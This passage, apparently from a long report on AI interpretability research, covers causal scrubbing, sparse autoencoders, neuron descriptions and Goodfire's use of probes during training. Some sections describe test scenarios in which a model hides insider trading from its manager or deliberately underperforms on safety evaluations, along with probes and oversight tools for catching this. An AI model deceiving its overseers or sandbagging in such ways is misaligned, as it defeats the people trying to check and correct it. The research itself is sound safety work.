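This kind of cancellation requires a model that makes mistakes, because scrubbing can't improve on perfect answers. Language models rarely predict the next word perfectly, so the problem can affect them. Scheurer and colleagues recommended looking at the loss on each example instead of only the average, and Redwood's researchers told them they had started doing so.

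In his reply, Shlegeris suggested thinking of causal scrubbing as a way to compute a strong prediction from a hypothesis. False hypotheses sometimes make true predictions, so some will pass. He regretted that Redwood had presented the method as a test of hypotheses. He also proposed a harsher version, in which an opponent chooses the permitted swaps that make the hypothesis look worst. Scheurer and colleagues agreed that this would catch their main examples, but expected it to reveal less about how wrong a hypothesis was. Redwood had already considered letting an opponent add detail to an explanation, but had not worked out what to do when the opponent's description of the model could not be merged with the original.

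Even Redwood's researchers disagreed about using averages. The argument for averages was that a network's components interfere with one another in ways that amount to noise, and an explanation of why the model does well shouldn't have to reproduce that noise. A commenter objected that something that makes no difference on average in one dataset may matter a great deal in another. The objection seems right if the purpose is to predict how a model will behave in new situations, which is what safety researchers mostly want. Comparing individual examples would at least show that the hypothesis had left something out.

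### The comparison with causal abstraction

Researchers at Stanford had been developing a similar approach, causal abstraction, since 2020. Both methods swap activations between inputs, but causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should have no effect if the hypothesis is right. In causal abstraction, researchers also make the corresponding change in the hypothesis and check whether it gives the same output as the network. For the three-number model, they might replace A's activation with one from an input whose first number is 2. The network's answer should then change in the way the hypothesis predicts.

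This difference makes causal scrubbing accept some uninformative explanations. For example, a hypothesis might claim that every node simply passes on the entire input. Every node would then have a different value for each input, so causal scrubbing has nothing to swap and the hypothesis passes perfectly. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, found that the Stanford method rejects explanations of this kind. Causal scrubbing is stricter in another way, because it gives each route through the network its own input and can therefore try combinations that the Stanford method can't. As a result, the computation can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation. The paper also found that each method accepted some hypotheses that another rejected. Garriga-Alonso also co-invented causal scrubbing.

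Geiger and colleagues later classified causal scrubbing as a form of ablation. They noted that it uses the simpler graph only to choose which inputs to swap and never intervenes on that graph. On their account, the method tests whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour, so it provides weaker evidence that the circuit's parts do what their labels suggest.

### Writing hypotheses by hand

Both approaches need somebody to supply the hypothesis. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss real structure. Studying the parentheses model, which has only six attention heads, took at least nine formal hypotheses on top of earlier manual work. A frontier model has thousands of heads and an enormous range of behaviours.

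Redwood tried to get more explanations by involving more people. Thomas advertised the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX), which brought participants to Berkeley in the winter of 2022–23 to explain behaviours of small language models. Causal scrubbing was meant to make their work comparable, so that Redwood would not have to judge every explanation from scratch. Neel Nanda, who later led interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was looking forward to seeing whether participants could use the method to discover circuits as well as verify them. He also worried that its standard for a legitimate circuit was too high. Shlegeris disagreed, arguing that if a network really has the structure a researcher describes, the swaps should not harm its performance.

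The other option was to automate the search for circuits, as ACDC did in 2023. This method, which causal scrubbing helped to inspire, starts with a dataset and a measure of performance and removes connections that have little effect on that measure. The remaining circuit shows which parts of the model matter for a task, but a researcher still has to work out what each part computes, which is the kind of explanation causal scrubbing was designed to check.

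### What became of the method

A few months after publication, Shlegeris wrote that his biggest regret about the project was thinking he knew how to interpret the scores. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95% as basically correct. But the scores Redwood had obtained could mean either that the explanations were mostly right and lacked only minor details, or that they were too incomplete to be useful for safety. He proposed judging explanations by what people could do with them, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail.

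In a later review he still considered the score the most reasonable measure available "by a pretty large margin", but he said the project's main contribution was its negative results, which led Redwood to abandon interpretability a few months later. He thought few others had adopted the method because it was tedious to implement and made their explanations look bad. Redwood released its software, although one of its researchers had advised people to write their own.

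A reply to his review cited some successful uses. Explanations of tiny networks that do modular arithmetic had held up quite well under causal scrubbing, and Marius Hobbhahn, who went on to lead Apollo, had used similar tests to confirm his solutions to interpretability puzzles. These were all toy models, so they don't contradict Shlegeris's view that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of anything larger.

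Other researchers kept working on how to test explanations formally. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turned the informal requirements for a circuit into statistical tests and applied them to published circuits. One requirement, minimality, is that a circuit should contain nothing superfluous. A circuit for completing the documentation of computer code passed that test, but the researchers could remove 20% of the connections from two others with little effect.

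By 2025 Geiger and colleagues had included causal scrubbing in their theoretical framework for interpretability, but it had not become the routine check that Redwood intended. Researchers still commonly swap in activations from other inputs. But Goodfire used a simpler kind of ablation to support its 2026 finding that a language model could do without the weakest 92% of its neuron activations. This method measures how much the model needs those activations, not whether anyone has explained the rest. By then, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved towards the standard Shlegeris recommended, judging work on model internals by its usefulness for a practical task.

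## Experiments at Apollo Research and Transluce

Redwood's researchers had to come up with an explanation before causal scrubbing could test it. Apollo and Transluce tried to automate an earlier step, finding the parts of a network that an explanation should mention. Apollo worked mostly on very small models until early 2025. Transluce started in October 2024 with a small model that many developers used, and has since moved towards training AI models to do the interpreting.

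### End-to-end sparse autoencoders

An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce a model's activations with as little squared error as possible. Squared error depends on how large a pattern is, not on whether the rest of the network uses it. Suppose that when a model processes the question about Australia's capital, its activations contain a pattern of size 10 that marks the text as a quiz and a pattern of size 1 that favours "Canberra". Leaving out the quiz pattern adds 100 to the squared error, while leaving out the other adds 1. An autoencoder that can use only one feature will keep the quiz pattern, even if later layers don't use it.

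In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) connected this problem to feature splitting, in which an autoencoder with a larger dictionary tends to divide one feature into several narrower ones. In the extreme case, the dictionary could have a separate entry for every training text. It would then describe the dataset and show little about the network.

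Apollo's remedy was to put the autoencoder inside the model and judge it by the model's output. The two training objectives are:

ordinary: |a − â|² + φ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

end-to-end: KL(ŷ, y) + φ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

Here a is the list of activations at one layer, â is its reconstruction, and φ sets how heavily training penalises the feature strengths f. The original model's probabilities for the next word are y, and ŷ are its probabilities when the later layers receive â instead of a. The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they match. Training updates only the autoencoder and leaves the model's weights fixed.

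However, the later layers might produce the right probabilities from â through computations that the original model never performs. Braun and colleagues therefore tried a third version that also penalises differences in the activations of all later layers. They compared the three versions on GPT-2 small, the model in which Redwood had found its indirect-object circuit. Each dictionary started with 46,080 features, and the unaltered model had a loss of 3.139.

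| Training objective | Features active per token (roughly a word) | Features in use overall | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, matching later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary autoencoder needed about twice as many active features to perform as well as the two end-to-end versions. With the same number of active features, both end-to-end versions raised the model's loss by less than 45% as much as the ordinary one did. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but giving the ordinary autoencoder a larger dictionary or twice as much data didn't noticeably improve it.

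The basic end-to-end version had a serious flaw, because it found quite different features when the researchers trained it twice from different random starting points. Many sets of features can apparently produce the same output, so a researcher who labels one set may be describing an accident of training. Matching the later layers mostly fixed this without making the features harder to understand, at least by an automated measure. In that measure, one language model described about 200 features from each autoencoder, and another used the descriptions to predict when the features would be active.

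Even the best of these autoencoders loses information that the model needs. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting just one of the leading autoencoders of the time usually made a language model predict text about as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq, who worked at Apollo, thought outsiders missed this because most papers reported losses on a linear scale, even though an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Neel Nanda agreed but warned that converting losses into computing power is difficult to do well.

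Apollo's study tested only GPT-2 small, which was already five years old, and a million-parameter model that wrote children's stories. The argument about squared error concerns the objective, so it applies to a model of any size, but the size of the improvement might be quite different in a model that companies use today.

### Splitting up the weights

A feature in the activations can tell a researcher that information about Australia is present, but not what the network does with it. The weights determine that. In January 2025 a team that included Braun, Bushnaq and Lee Sharkey turned to the weights in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, treats all the weights of a trained network as one long list, θ, and splits it into components of the same length:

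θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

A network's weights can be written as a sum of components in countless ways. The team wanted the one that gives the shortest description of what the network does on each input, averaged over the training data. In practice, the method adjusts the components so that they add up to the original weights, a few of them are enough to process any one input, and each is simple, meaning roughly that it reads and writes few independent directions in the activations.

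The method uses gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in a weight, to estimate how much each component affects the output for a given input. It then runs the network on that input with only the few most important components and penalises any difference from the original output.

The team tested this on a toy model of superposition, where they knew the right answer. The model receives five numbers, squeezes them into two, and tries to recover the original five:

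h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix W contains a pair of numbers for each input, and each pair can be drawn as an arrow in a plane. In training, most inputs are zero most of the time, and the model learns to space its five arrows evenly, 72 degrees apart.

Suppose each arrow has length 1, the first input is 1, and the other inputs are 0. Before the constant b is added, the first output is 1, the two neighbouring outputs are each cos 72°, or about 0.31, and the other two are each cos 144°, or about −0.81. ReLU removes the negative values, and setting b to −0.31 removes the 0.31s. That also lowers the first output to 0.69, which the model can correct by making the arrows slightly longer. Five features can therefore share two dimensions as long as they rarely occur together.

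The model has five mechanisms, one for each input, and each uses only that input's arrow. Parameter decomposition recovered them as five components, each containing almost exactly one of the arrows and close to zero everywhere else, although the arrows came out somewhat too short. The team also recovered known mechanisms from other toy networks, including some that were spread over more than one layer.

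Apollo's interpretability team was still substantial at this point. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), which came out the same month, had six Apollo authors. But Apollo soon wound down this research in favour of its work on scheming, and Sharkey, Braun and Bushnaq continued working on parameter decomposition at Goodfire.

Their next paper, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (June 2025), dealt with two practical faults of the original method, its computing cost and its sensitivity to the settings a researcher chose. The new version splits each weight matrix into very simple pieces and trains a small network to predict how important each piece is for a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then multiplies each piece by

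m = g + (1 − g)r

where g is the predicted importance and r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. A piece with an importance of 0 may end up anywhere between absent and full strength, and one with an importance of 0.2 anywhere between 0.2 and 1. The network's output must stay the same whatever the random numbers are, while a separate penalty pushes the predicted importances down.

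Causal scrubbing similarly altered whatever should not matter under a hypothesis, but researchers had to write that hypothesis by hand. This method has to find the pieces and predict their importance automatically, though a researcher must still work out what each piece does.

The new version found the mechanisms in toy models more accurately, without shortening the vectors, and worked on slightly larger networks than the old one could, though these were still toy models. The two papers show that the approach can recover mechanisms that are already known, but they provide no evidence about language models in use.

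### Apollo's deception probes

Apollo also applied a much simpler tool, the linear probe, to a much larger model. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (February 2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Bilal Chughtai, Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta that anyone can download.

They tried two sets of training data. One had the model make simple factual statements under paired instructions, either to be honest or to be dishonest. The other consisted of responses to short role-playing scenarios. The researchers then tested whether the probes still worked in more realistic situations. In one, the model acts as a stock trader, trades on an insider tip and hides this from its manager. In another, it deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous capabilities.

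Across the test sets, the probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers set the threshold for flagging a response so that the probe wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses unrelated to deception. At that threshold, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

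Even with that detection rate, most of the probe's alarms could be false if deception is rare. Suppose a model writes a million responses and 100 of them are deceptive. The probe would catch 95 to 99 of these and also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so roughly 99 out of every 100 alarms would be false. A company might still find the probe useful if it could check the flagged responses cheaply with another method, but it could hardly block them all.

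The paper concluded that probes were promising for monitoring but did not perform well enough to be a robust defence against deception. Honest responses from ordinary chat are also easy to distinguish from deceptive ones. The probe might produce more false alarms when a model honestly discusses fraud, or has a reason to lie but doesn't. And because the researchers designed the test situations to elicit deception, it is uncertain whether the probe would detect deception that arises without such a setup.

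Of Apollo's interpretability experiments, this one is the most relevant to models in use. Llama 3.3 was a capable general-purpose model when the study came out, and adding a probe to such a model takes little extra compute. Using a probe on a closed model would still require the developer's cooperation.

### Describing every neuron in a Llama model

Transluce's first large project studied individual neurons. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) produced descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a smaller relative of the model in Apollo's probe study. They built on 2023 OpenAI research that used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2.

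Their pipeline first runs a large collection of web pages and chat conversations through the model and saves the passages on which each neuron is most active. Neurons in this model can take both positive and negative values, so the pipeline collects passages for both extremes. The two extremes are sometimes related. For example, one neuron was strongly positive for phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern Sierra", and strongly negative for places in the Pacific Northwest.

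A language model, called the explainer, then reads 10 to 20 of these passages, with the most active words marked, and generates a description. It does this many times with different selections of passages, because its descriptions vary widely in quality. For a neuron that responds to fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", the explainer's first five descriptions included "specific terms related to technical information", which scored 0.01, and a list of the fragments, which scored 0.86.

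To score a description, a third model, the simulator, uses it to predict how active the neuron will be at each word in a set of new passages. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. Each test uses 20 passages on which the neuron is very active and 5 random ones. The random passages lower the scores of descriptions that are too broad, because such descriptions lead the simulator to predict activity where there is none.

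Transluce trained a better explainer, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, on the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons. It then used this explainer to generate 25 descriptions of every neuron in the Llama model and kept the best one for each. The whole job cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

To test the automatic descriptions, one of the researchers wrote descriptions of 100 random neurons by hand. This researcher had scored highest of four people in a trial and could revise each description after seeing its score. On new passages, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55, and the automatic description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons. But Transluce had trained the simulator used for scoring on machine-written descriptions, which may have favoured the automatic ones. With a larger simulator that had no such training, the averages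 fell to 0.38 and 0.34, and the automatic description scored higher for 65 neurons.

The human expert needed about 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that rate, describing one extreme of every neuron by hand would take more than 27,000 hours, which makes the task impractical without the pipeline.

The descriptions are much less complete than the comparison with a human suggests. A correlation of 0.61 accounts for only about 37% of the variation in a neuron's activity, even on passages chosen mostly because the neuron was very active on them. Choi and colleagues noted that neurons that matter for a particular answer often have more moderate activations, which the descriptions may not cover, and that describing what a neuron responds to doesn't explain how the model reaches a decision.

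### Monitor and the model that thinks 9.11 exceeds 9.8

Transluce used the descriptions to build Monitor, an interface for searching a model's neurons by meaning. A user types a prompt, selects part of the model's answer, and sees which neurons were unusually active or had the most influence on that part. An AI assistant groups the neurons by their descriptions and points out groups that look out of place. The user can then strengthen or switch off a group by describing it in ordinary language.

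Transluce's best-known example concerned a mistake that many language models made in 2024. Asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, the Llama model answered 9.11. Monitor identified two unexpected groups of neurons, one connected with the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the other with Bible verses. These suggest that the model was treating the numbers as dates or verses, since 9/11 comes after 9/8 and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. When the researchers switched off the Bible-verse neurons, the model gave the right answer.

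The intervention shows that these neurons contributed to the error. It is less certain that the model was treating the numbers as Bible verses. Choi and colleagues reported that neurons with "Bible" descriptions were also active on texts unrelated to the Bible, possibly because of superposition. The neurons might respond to something more general, such as numbered items in a sequence, which is common in biblical text.

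Llama 3.1 8B was a real product that developers could build on, so Monitor went further than work on toy models. But a person could notice the 9.11 error without Monitor. Using the tool to find the error's cause doesn't show how often it would find errors nobody had noticed, and finding those would be more valuable to a company.

### Circuits made of neurons

Transluce's decision to describe neurons went against the common view that researchers need sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to separate overlapping features. Transluce tested that view more directly in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, published in November 2025 and later at the machine learning conference ICML. Arora, Wu and colleagues compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of SAE features. They found that the neurons were "as sparse a feature basis as SAEs", so a researcher doesn't need more neurons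 than SAE features to account for a behaviour.

Their method works backwards from an answer, using gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the model ranking one word above another. It keeps the neurons with the largest contributions and estimates the connections between them in the same way. The researchers then intervene on the selected neurons to check that they control the answer.

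One test concerned grammar. A model that reads "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. A circuit of roughly 100 neurons was enough to control such choices. Another test used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that handled particular steps, including the one from city to state, and could change the final answer by steering them.

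The steering result is stronger evidence than a circuit that preserves the model's performance. If a set of neurons represents the state, steering them toward another state should make the model give that state's capital, and a wrong explanation would be unlikely to predict this. However, the tests covered short questions with a fixed form, and a few hundred neurons may not be enough to explain a long answer.

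The practical advantage of neurons is that they need no extra training, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to be trained separately for each model and usually for each layer. Interest in neurons has grown since. Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported that neurons are sparse and predictable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They too worked on models with downloadable weights, and none of this research establishes how well the approach works on the best closed models.

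### Models trained to explain other models

A complete list of neurons is still too long for a person to read. Since late 2025, Transluce has worked on models that take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (November 2025), Belinda Li and colleagues, including Jacob Steinhardt, tested whether a language model could learn to describe what happens inside it. They used existing interpretability methods to produce the correct answers for training. For example, they swapped an activation, recorded how the output changed, and trained a model to predict the change. They also trained models to describe features and to identify which words of a prompt had influenced an answer. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models answered new questions of the same kinds with some success.

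Models generally explained themselves better than other models explained them, even when the other model was more capable. This suggests that a model has some usable access to its own computations. But the training answers came from interpretability methods with known faults, and a model trained on those answers can learn the faults too.

A month later Transluce introduced predictive concept decoders, which have two parts. An encoder turns the activations of the model under study into a short list of active concepts, much like a sparse autoencoder. A decoder, itself a language model, answers a question using only this list. Transluce first trains the two parts together on a large amount of ordinary text, where the decoder predicts what the model under study will write next, and then trains them to answer questions.

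The short list lets people check the decoder's work. If the decoder's output is that a user is probably a teenager, a researcher can look at which concepts it had available. Transluce tested whether the system could detect that a model was responding to a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around its safety training) or had used a secret hint, and whether it could identify which concept researchers had inserted into the model's activations. Both the concept descriptions and the system's answers became more accurate with more training data. This is encouraging for a method that is supposed to improve with scale, though the model under study was again a small Llama.

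Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes a related approach that doesn't use the list of concepts. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as part of its input and answer any question about them. In one test, researchers had trained a model to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle could recover secrets of this kind from the model's activations. It also improved with more, and more varied, training data.

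Transluce took up this approach in August 2026 with *Scaling Activation Oracles to Trillion-Parameter Models*. A trillion parameters is more than 100 times the size of the Llama model that Transluce started with. Some models of about that size have downloadable weights, and companies use them, so size is no longer a reason to think these methods apply only to small research models. However, an oracle's answers are harder to verify than a probe's. An oracle can give a fluent, plausible answer that is false, and a researcher who doesn't already know the secret has no simple way to tell.

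In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposed training a model on a very large number of experiments on other models, each written as a short computer program. When someone asks a question, the model would translate it into a program whose result anyone can check, then find inputs that produce the result the question asks about.

His example is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. The program generates 20 tasks and gives each to the model twice, once with a label indicating a safety evaluation and once without. Another AI model rates the technical skill of every reply from 0 to 10. If the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the label, the program reports a gap. The oversight model must predict which kinds of task will produce a gap.

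Steinhardt argues that training data of this kind can never be wrong, because running the program always gives the correct result. That is true of the program's result, but the program may not test what the question asks. A gap of 1.5 points might mean that the label distracted the model or that the rating model was inconsistent, so somebody still has to judge whether the program measures sandbagging.

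In the plan, the model's internals are one source of evidence among several. The programs can read or replace activations, but they can also change the prompt, fine-tune the model or collect its answers, and the sandbagging example needs only the answers. The plan dates from July 2026 and Transluce has not yet built the system, so the plan is better evidence of where Transluce's research is going than of what the methods can do.

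### Docent

Transluce's tool Docent uses language models to search the transcripts of AI agents for patterns and to compare groups of transcripts. Each transcript records an agent's messages, the commands it ran and the results it received. One evaluation can produce thousands of long transcripts, far more than a person could read, and researchers can't tell from the final score why an agent failed.

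Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) examines why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than the older GPT-5 Codex on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. Terminal-Bench tests how well agents carry out complicated tasks by typing commands into a computer. Transluce ran the test again, found a gap of 11.4 points, and used Docent to compare one model's failures with the other's successes on the same tasks.

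Docent identified timeouts as a likely cause in less than an hour. GPT-5.1 Codex ran out of time on 49% of its attempts, compared with 29% for the older model, often while waiting for a long process such as a training run or a large installation to finish. The agents' instructions didn't mention a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, GPT-5.1 Codex was ahead by 7 points.

The last comparison doesn't prove that the newer model is better, because leaving out the tasks with timeouts may leave out the ones that are hardest for it. But a developer could test the diagnosis by mentioning the time limit or extending it. The models are commercial and their weights are secret, so Transluce couldn't have examined their neurons, but it was able to make the diagnosis without doing so.

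Like Monitor, Docent is used to investigate why a model got something wrong, and it works on the models that most customers use. But it can find only causes that leave some trace in the transcript. If an agent keeps its reasons out of both its written reasoning and its actions, reading more transcripts may not help.

### How much of Transluce's work still looks inside models

Transluce's *Research* page lists 29 items up to early November 2026. Three are news or the founders' letter. The other 26 fall into three categories:

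| Category | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models for oversight | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Evaluations | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Incident investigations | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Six of Transluce's ten research reports from 2024 and 2025 study model internals. These six are all of its oversight reports from that period, and they include the work on neuron descriptions, Monitor, circuits and concept decoders, and a study of how models represent their users.

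Only one of the 16 items from 2026, the one on activation oracles, is clearly about reading a model's internals. Steinhardt's plan includes reading internals among other tools. Other oversight reports from 2026 are about predicting the effects of fine-tuning and getting a model to produce an exact piece of text. The evaluations cover subjects such as mental health, and the incident investigations examine what AI agents have done on the public internet, including attempts to get data from American and Canadian government websites.

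Counting titles somewhat exaggerates the change. Three of the incident investigations are short posts on a volunteer blog, while scaling an activation oracle to a trillion parameters is a large project. Transluce also still employs people who work on model internals. But interpretability used to be the majority of Transluce's published research, and it now accounts for only three of 16 items, even on a generous count that includes Steinhardt's plan and the January 2026 essay that preceded it.

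Access probably explains some of this, since Transluce increasingly studies commercial models and the agents built on them. Even the published terms of its pilot inside OpenAI don't mention activations, though they promise Transluce's staff raw chains of thought (the models' written reasoning) and records of past tests.

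## Goodfire's experiments and the dispute over training on model internals

Apollo and Transluce mostly examined models after training. Goodfire also wants to use model internals during training so that developers can choose what a model learns, an approach it calls intentional design. A reliable method would be valuable to anyone who trains models, but many safety researchers fear that training on internals will make the tools for inspecting them unreliable.

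### Arithmetic and pirate speech

Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, described the plan in February 2026 in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. He complained that developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data and train again, without seeing what the model learns from any particular text.

His example is a text in which a model does basic arithmetic while talking like a pirate. The developer wants only the arithmetic, but a model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also starts talking like a pirate all the time.

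Models learn by gradient descent. For each batch of text, the training software calculates how to change the weights slightly so that the model would predict the text better. It can also calculate the direction in which training pushes the activations, g. Goodfire compares this direction with each feature in a sparse autoencoder:

score = average over the text of f × (d · g)

Here d is the feature's pattern, f is its strength at a given token, and d · g is large when d and g point the same way. A feature therefore gets a high score if it is active in the text and training would strengthen it. In McGrath's example, the affected features included pirate speech, but also encouraging language and "transitional phrases beginning with So", which have little to do with arithmetic. He admitted that the method was somewhat hacky. It breaks down the update only indirectly, by its effect on activations.

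The obvious next step is to delete the pirate direction from the gradient. If d has length 1, the new gradient is

g′ = g − (g · d)d

Suppose g is (3, 1), where the first number is the push towards the pirate pattern. Deleting that push leaves (0, 1). This works at first, but the training texts are still in pirate speech, so the model can still reduce its error by predicting words like "matey". In a long training run, the model will eventually learn another pattern that makes those words more likely. It then talks like a pirate, and the original pirate feature may no longer reveal it.

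McGrath's alternative is "not fighting" gradient descent, which means changing the training setup so that it doesn't push the model to learn the unwanted behaviour. For example, a developer can add the pirate pattern to the activations during training. The model then already talks like a pirate, so its weights don't need to change to produce pirate speech. Once the developer stops adding the pattern, the pirate speech should disappear and the arithmetic should remain.

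Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, expressed this idea mathematically. They started from a standard result about training a model on rewards:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

The reward for an answer is r, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose a model gives 10% of its answers in pirate speech, and the reward is accidentally higher by 2β for those answers than for equally correct plain ones. Training multiplies the odds of a pirate answer by e², or about 7.4, which raises its share to

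(0.1 × 7.4) ÷ (0.1 × 7.4 + 0.9) ≈ 45%

A developer could subtract a score for pirate speech from the reward, which would leave the share of pirate answers at 10%. Or she could steer the model to give 45% pirate answers during training. Training would then leave the model's underlying tendency toward pirate speech unchanged, and the share would return to 10% when she stopped steering.

Neel Nanda gave an intuitive explanation in a 2026 forum post, *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Gradient descent usually finds the easiest way for a model to do well. The developer's intervention therefore has to be extremely robust if the model can do well only by breaking it. If the model can also do well by learning something the developer wants, the intervention only has to be harder to break than that is to learn.

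McGrath acknowledged that a developer could solve the pirate problem without interpretability by generating arithmetic solutions in plain English. He hopes that with interpretability, a user could instead complain about the pirate talk and the software would convert the complaint into changes to the right parts of the model. But Goodfire's techniques so far handle only fairly simple behaviours, and they depend on a good list of features. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 interview, McGrath and Dan Balsam said that Goodfire was moving from sparse autoencoders towards studying the geometric structure of activations.

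### Using probes to reward corrections

In Goodfire's first published test of intentional design, *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to supply the reward in reinforcement learning rather than splitting up gradients. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a numerical score (the reward) for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. Checking a long factual answer takes a lot of work because somebody has to look up every claim.

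The team worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter Google model with downloadable weights, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. The procedure had four stages:

1. Gemma answered the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, picked out the claims that could be checked and used web search to decide which were false.
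2. The team trained two probes on Gemma's activations to imitate Gemini's labels. One finds where each claim begins and ends, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is false. The second had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out examples.
3. When that probe flagged a claim, the software asked Gemma to maintain, retract or correct it.
4. Two further probes, also trained on Gemini's verdicts, estimated whether a retraction or correction had succeeded.

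The last two probes supplied the reward. The software multiplied their score by two ratings from the original Gemma, one for legibility and one for relevance. Since retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, the team also adjusted the rewards to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions at about 60 to 40.

The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, not those of the model in training. The frozen copy processed the text that the trained model had written. The trained model could therefore raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing how it represented a false claim internally. It could still have found text that misled the frozen copy, but the ratings for legibility and relevance made this harder.

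After about 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. For every 100 hallucinations in the original model's answers, the reduction breaks down like this:

| Source of the reduction | Hallucinations avoided |
|---|---|
| The retrained model makes fewer false claims | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer prevent later errors | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions repair false claims, minus any new errors | 13 |
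| Total | 58 |

Only the first 10 percentage points come from the retrained model on its own. The rest require the developer to keep running the probes while the model answers, insert corrections, and choose the best of 32 attempts at each one. Training improved those corrections, so the probes don't account for all of the remaining 48 points. But the original Gemma, with no retraining, also made far fewer errors when the software flagged its claims and inserted its own corrections. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter summary of the paper, reports that these insertions alone prevented 24.9% of its hallucinations. The total reduction for the untrained model was about 31%, so the developer could get a little over half of the headline reduction without changing any weights.

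When Goodfire announced its Series B, it credited interpretability during training with halving a model's hallucinations. That overstated the benefit, since a company that downloaded the retrained weights and used them in the ordinary way would get a reduction of about 10%.

The system's monitoring probes caught only 56% of the false claims when the software inserted corrections into the answer. Of the claims they caught, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the remaining 42%.

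The cost saving is more impressive. Prasad and colleagues estimated that using Gemini with web search as the judge for the first 300 steps would have cost about $344,000, roughly 90 times the $3,800 or so it cost to compute the rewards with probes. The probe figure excludes the cost of the labels that Gemini supplied for training the probes. Goodfire's summary gives roughly $2,500 for all 360 steps, which is hard to reconcile with the paper, but either figure is far below the cost of the judge.

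A cheaper alternative was to have Gemma rate its own corrections from 1 to 10. When each method was used to choose from 256 attempts, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those based on its ratings. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about a correction's quality that it didn't use when rating it.

The team checked whether training had damaged the model in other ways. On nine of ten standard benchmarks, scores changed by no more than one percentage point. The exception was MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the score fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. On the MATH benchmark, the original Gemma scored only 23.3% in Goodfire's setup, compared with 83.8% in Google's own report, so the setup could easily have missed a loss of mathematical ability.

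Without inserted corrections, the retrained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't reduce its hallucinations by saying less. Gemini preferred the retrained model's answers in 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons, so their general quality seems to have stayed about the same. However, Gemini also supplied the training labels and judged the final results. If it wrongly labels some true claims as false, the probes would learn the same mistake and the evaluation would reward it. Goodfire's researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

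### The argument that training destroys the check

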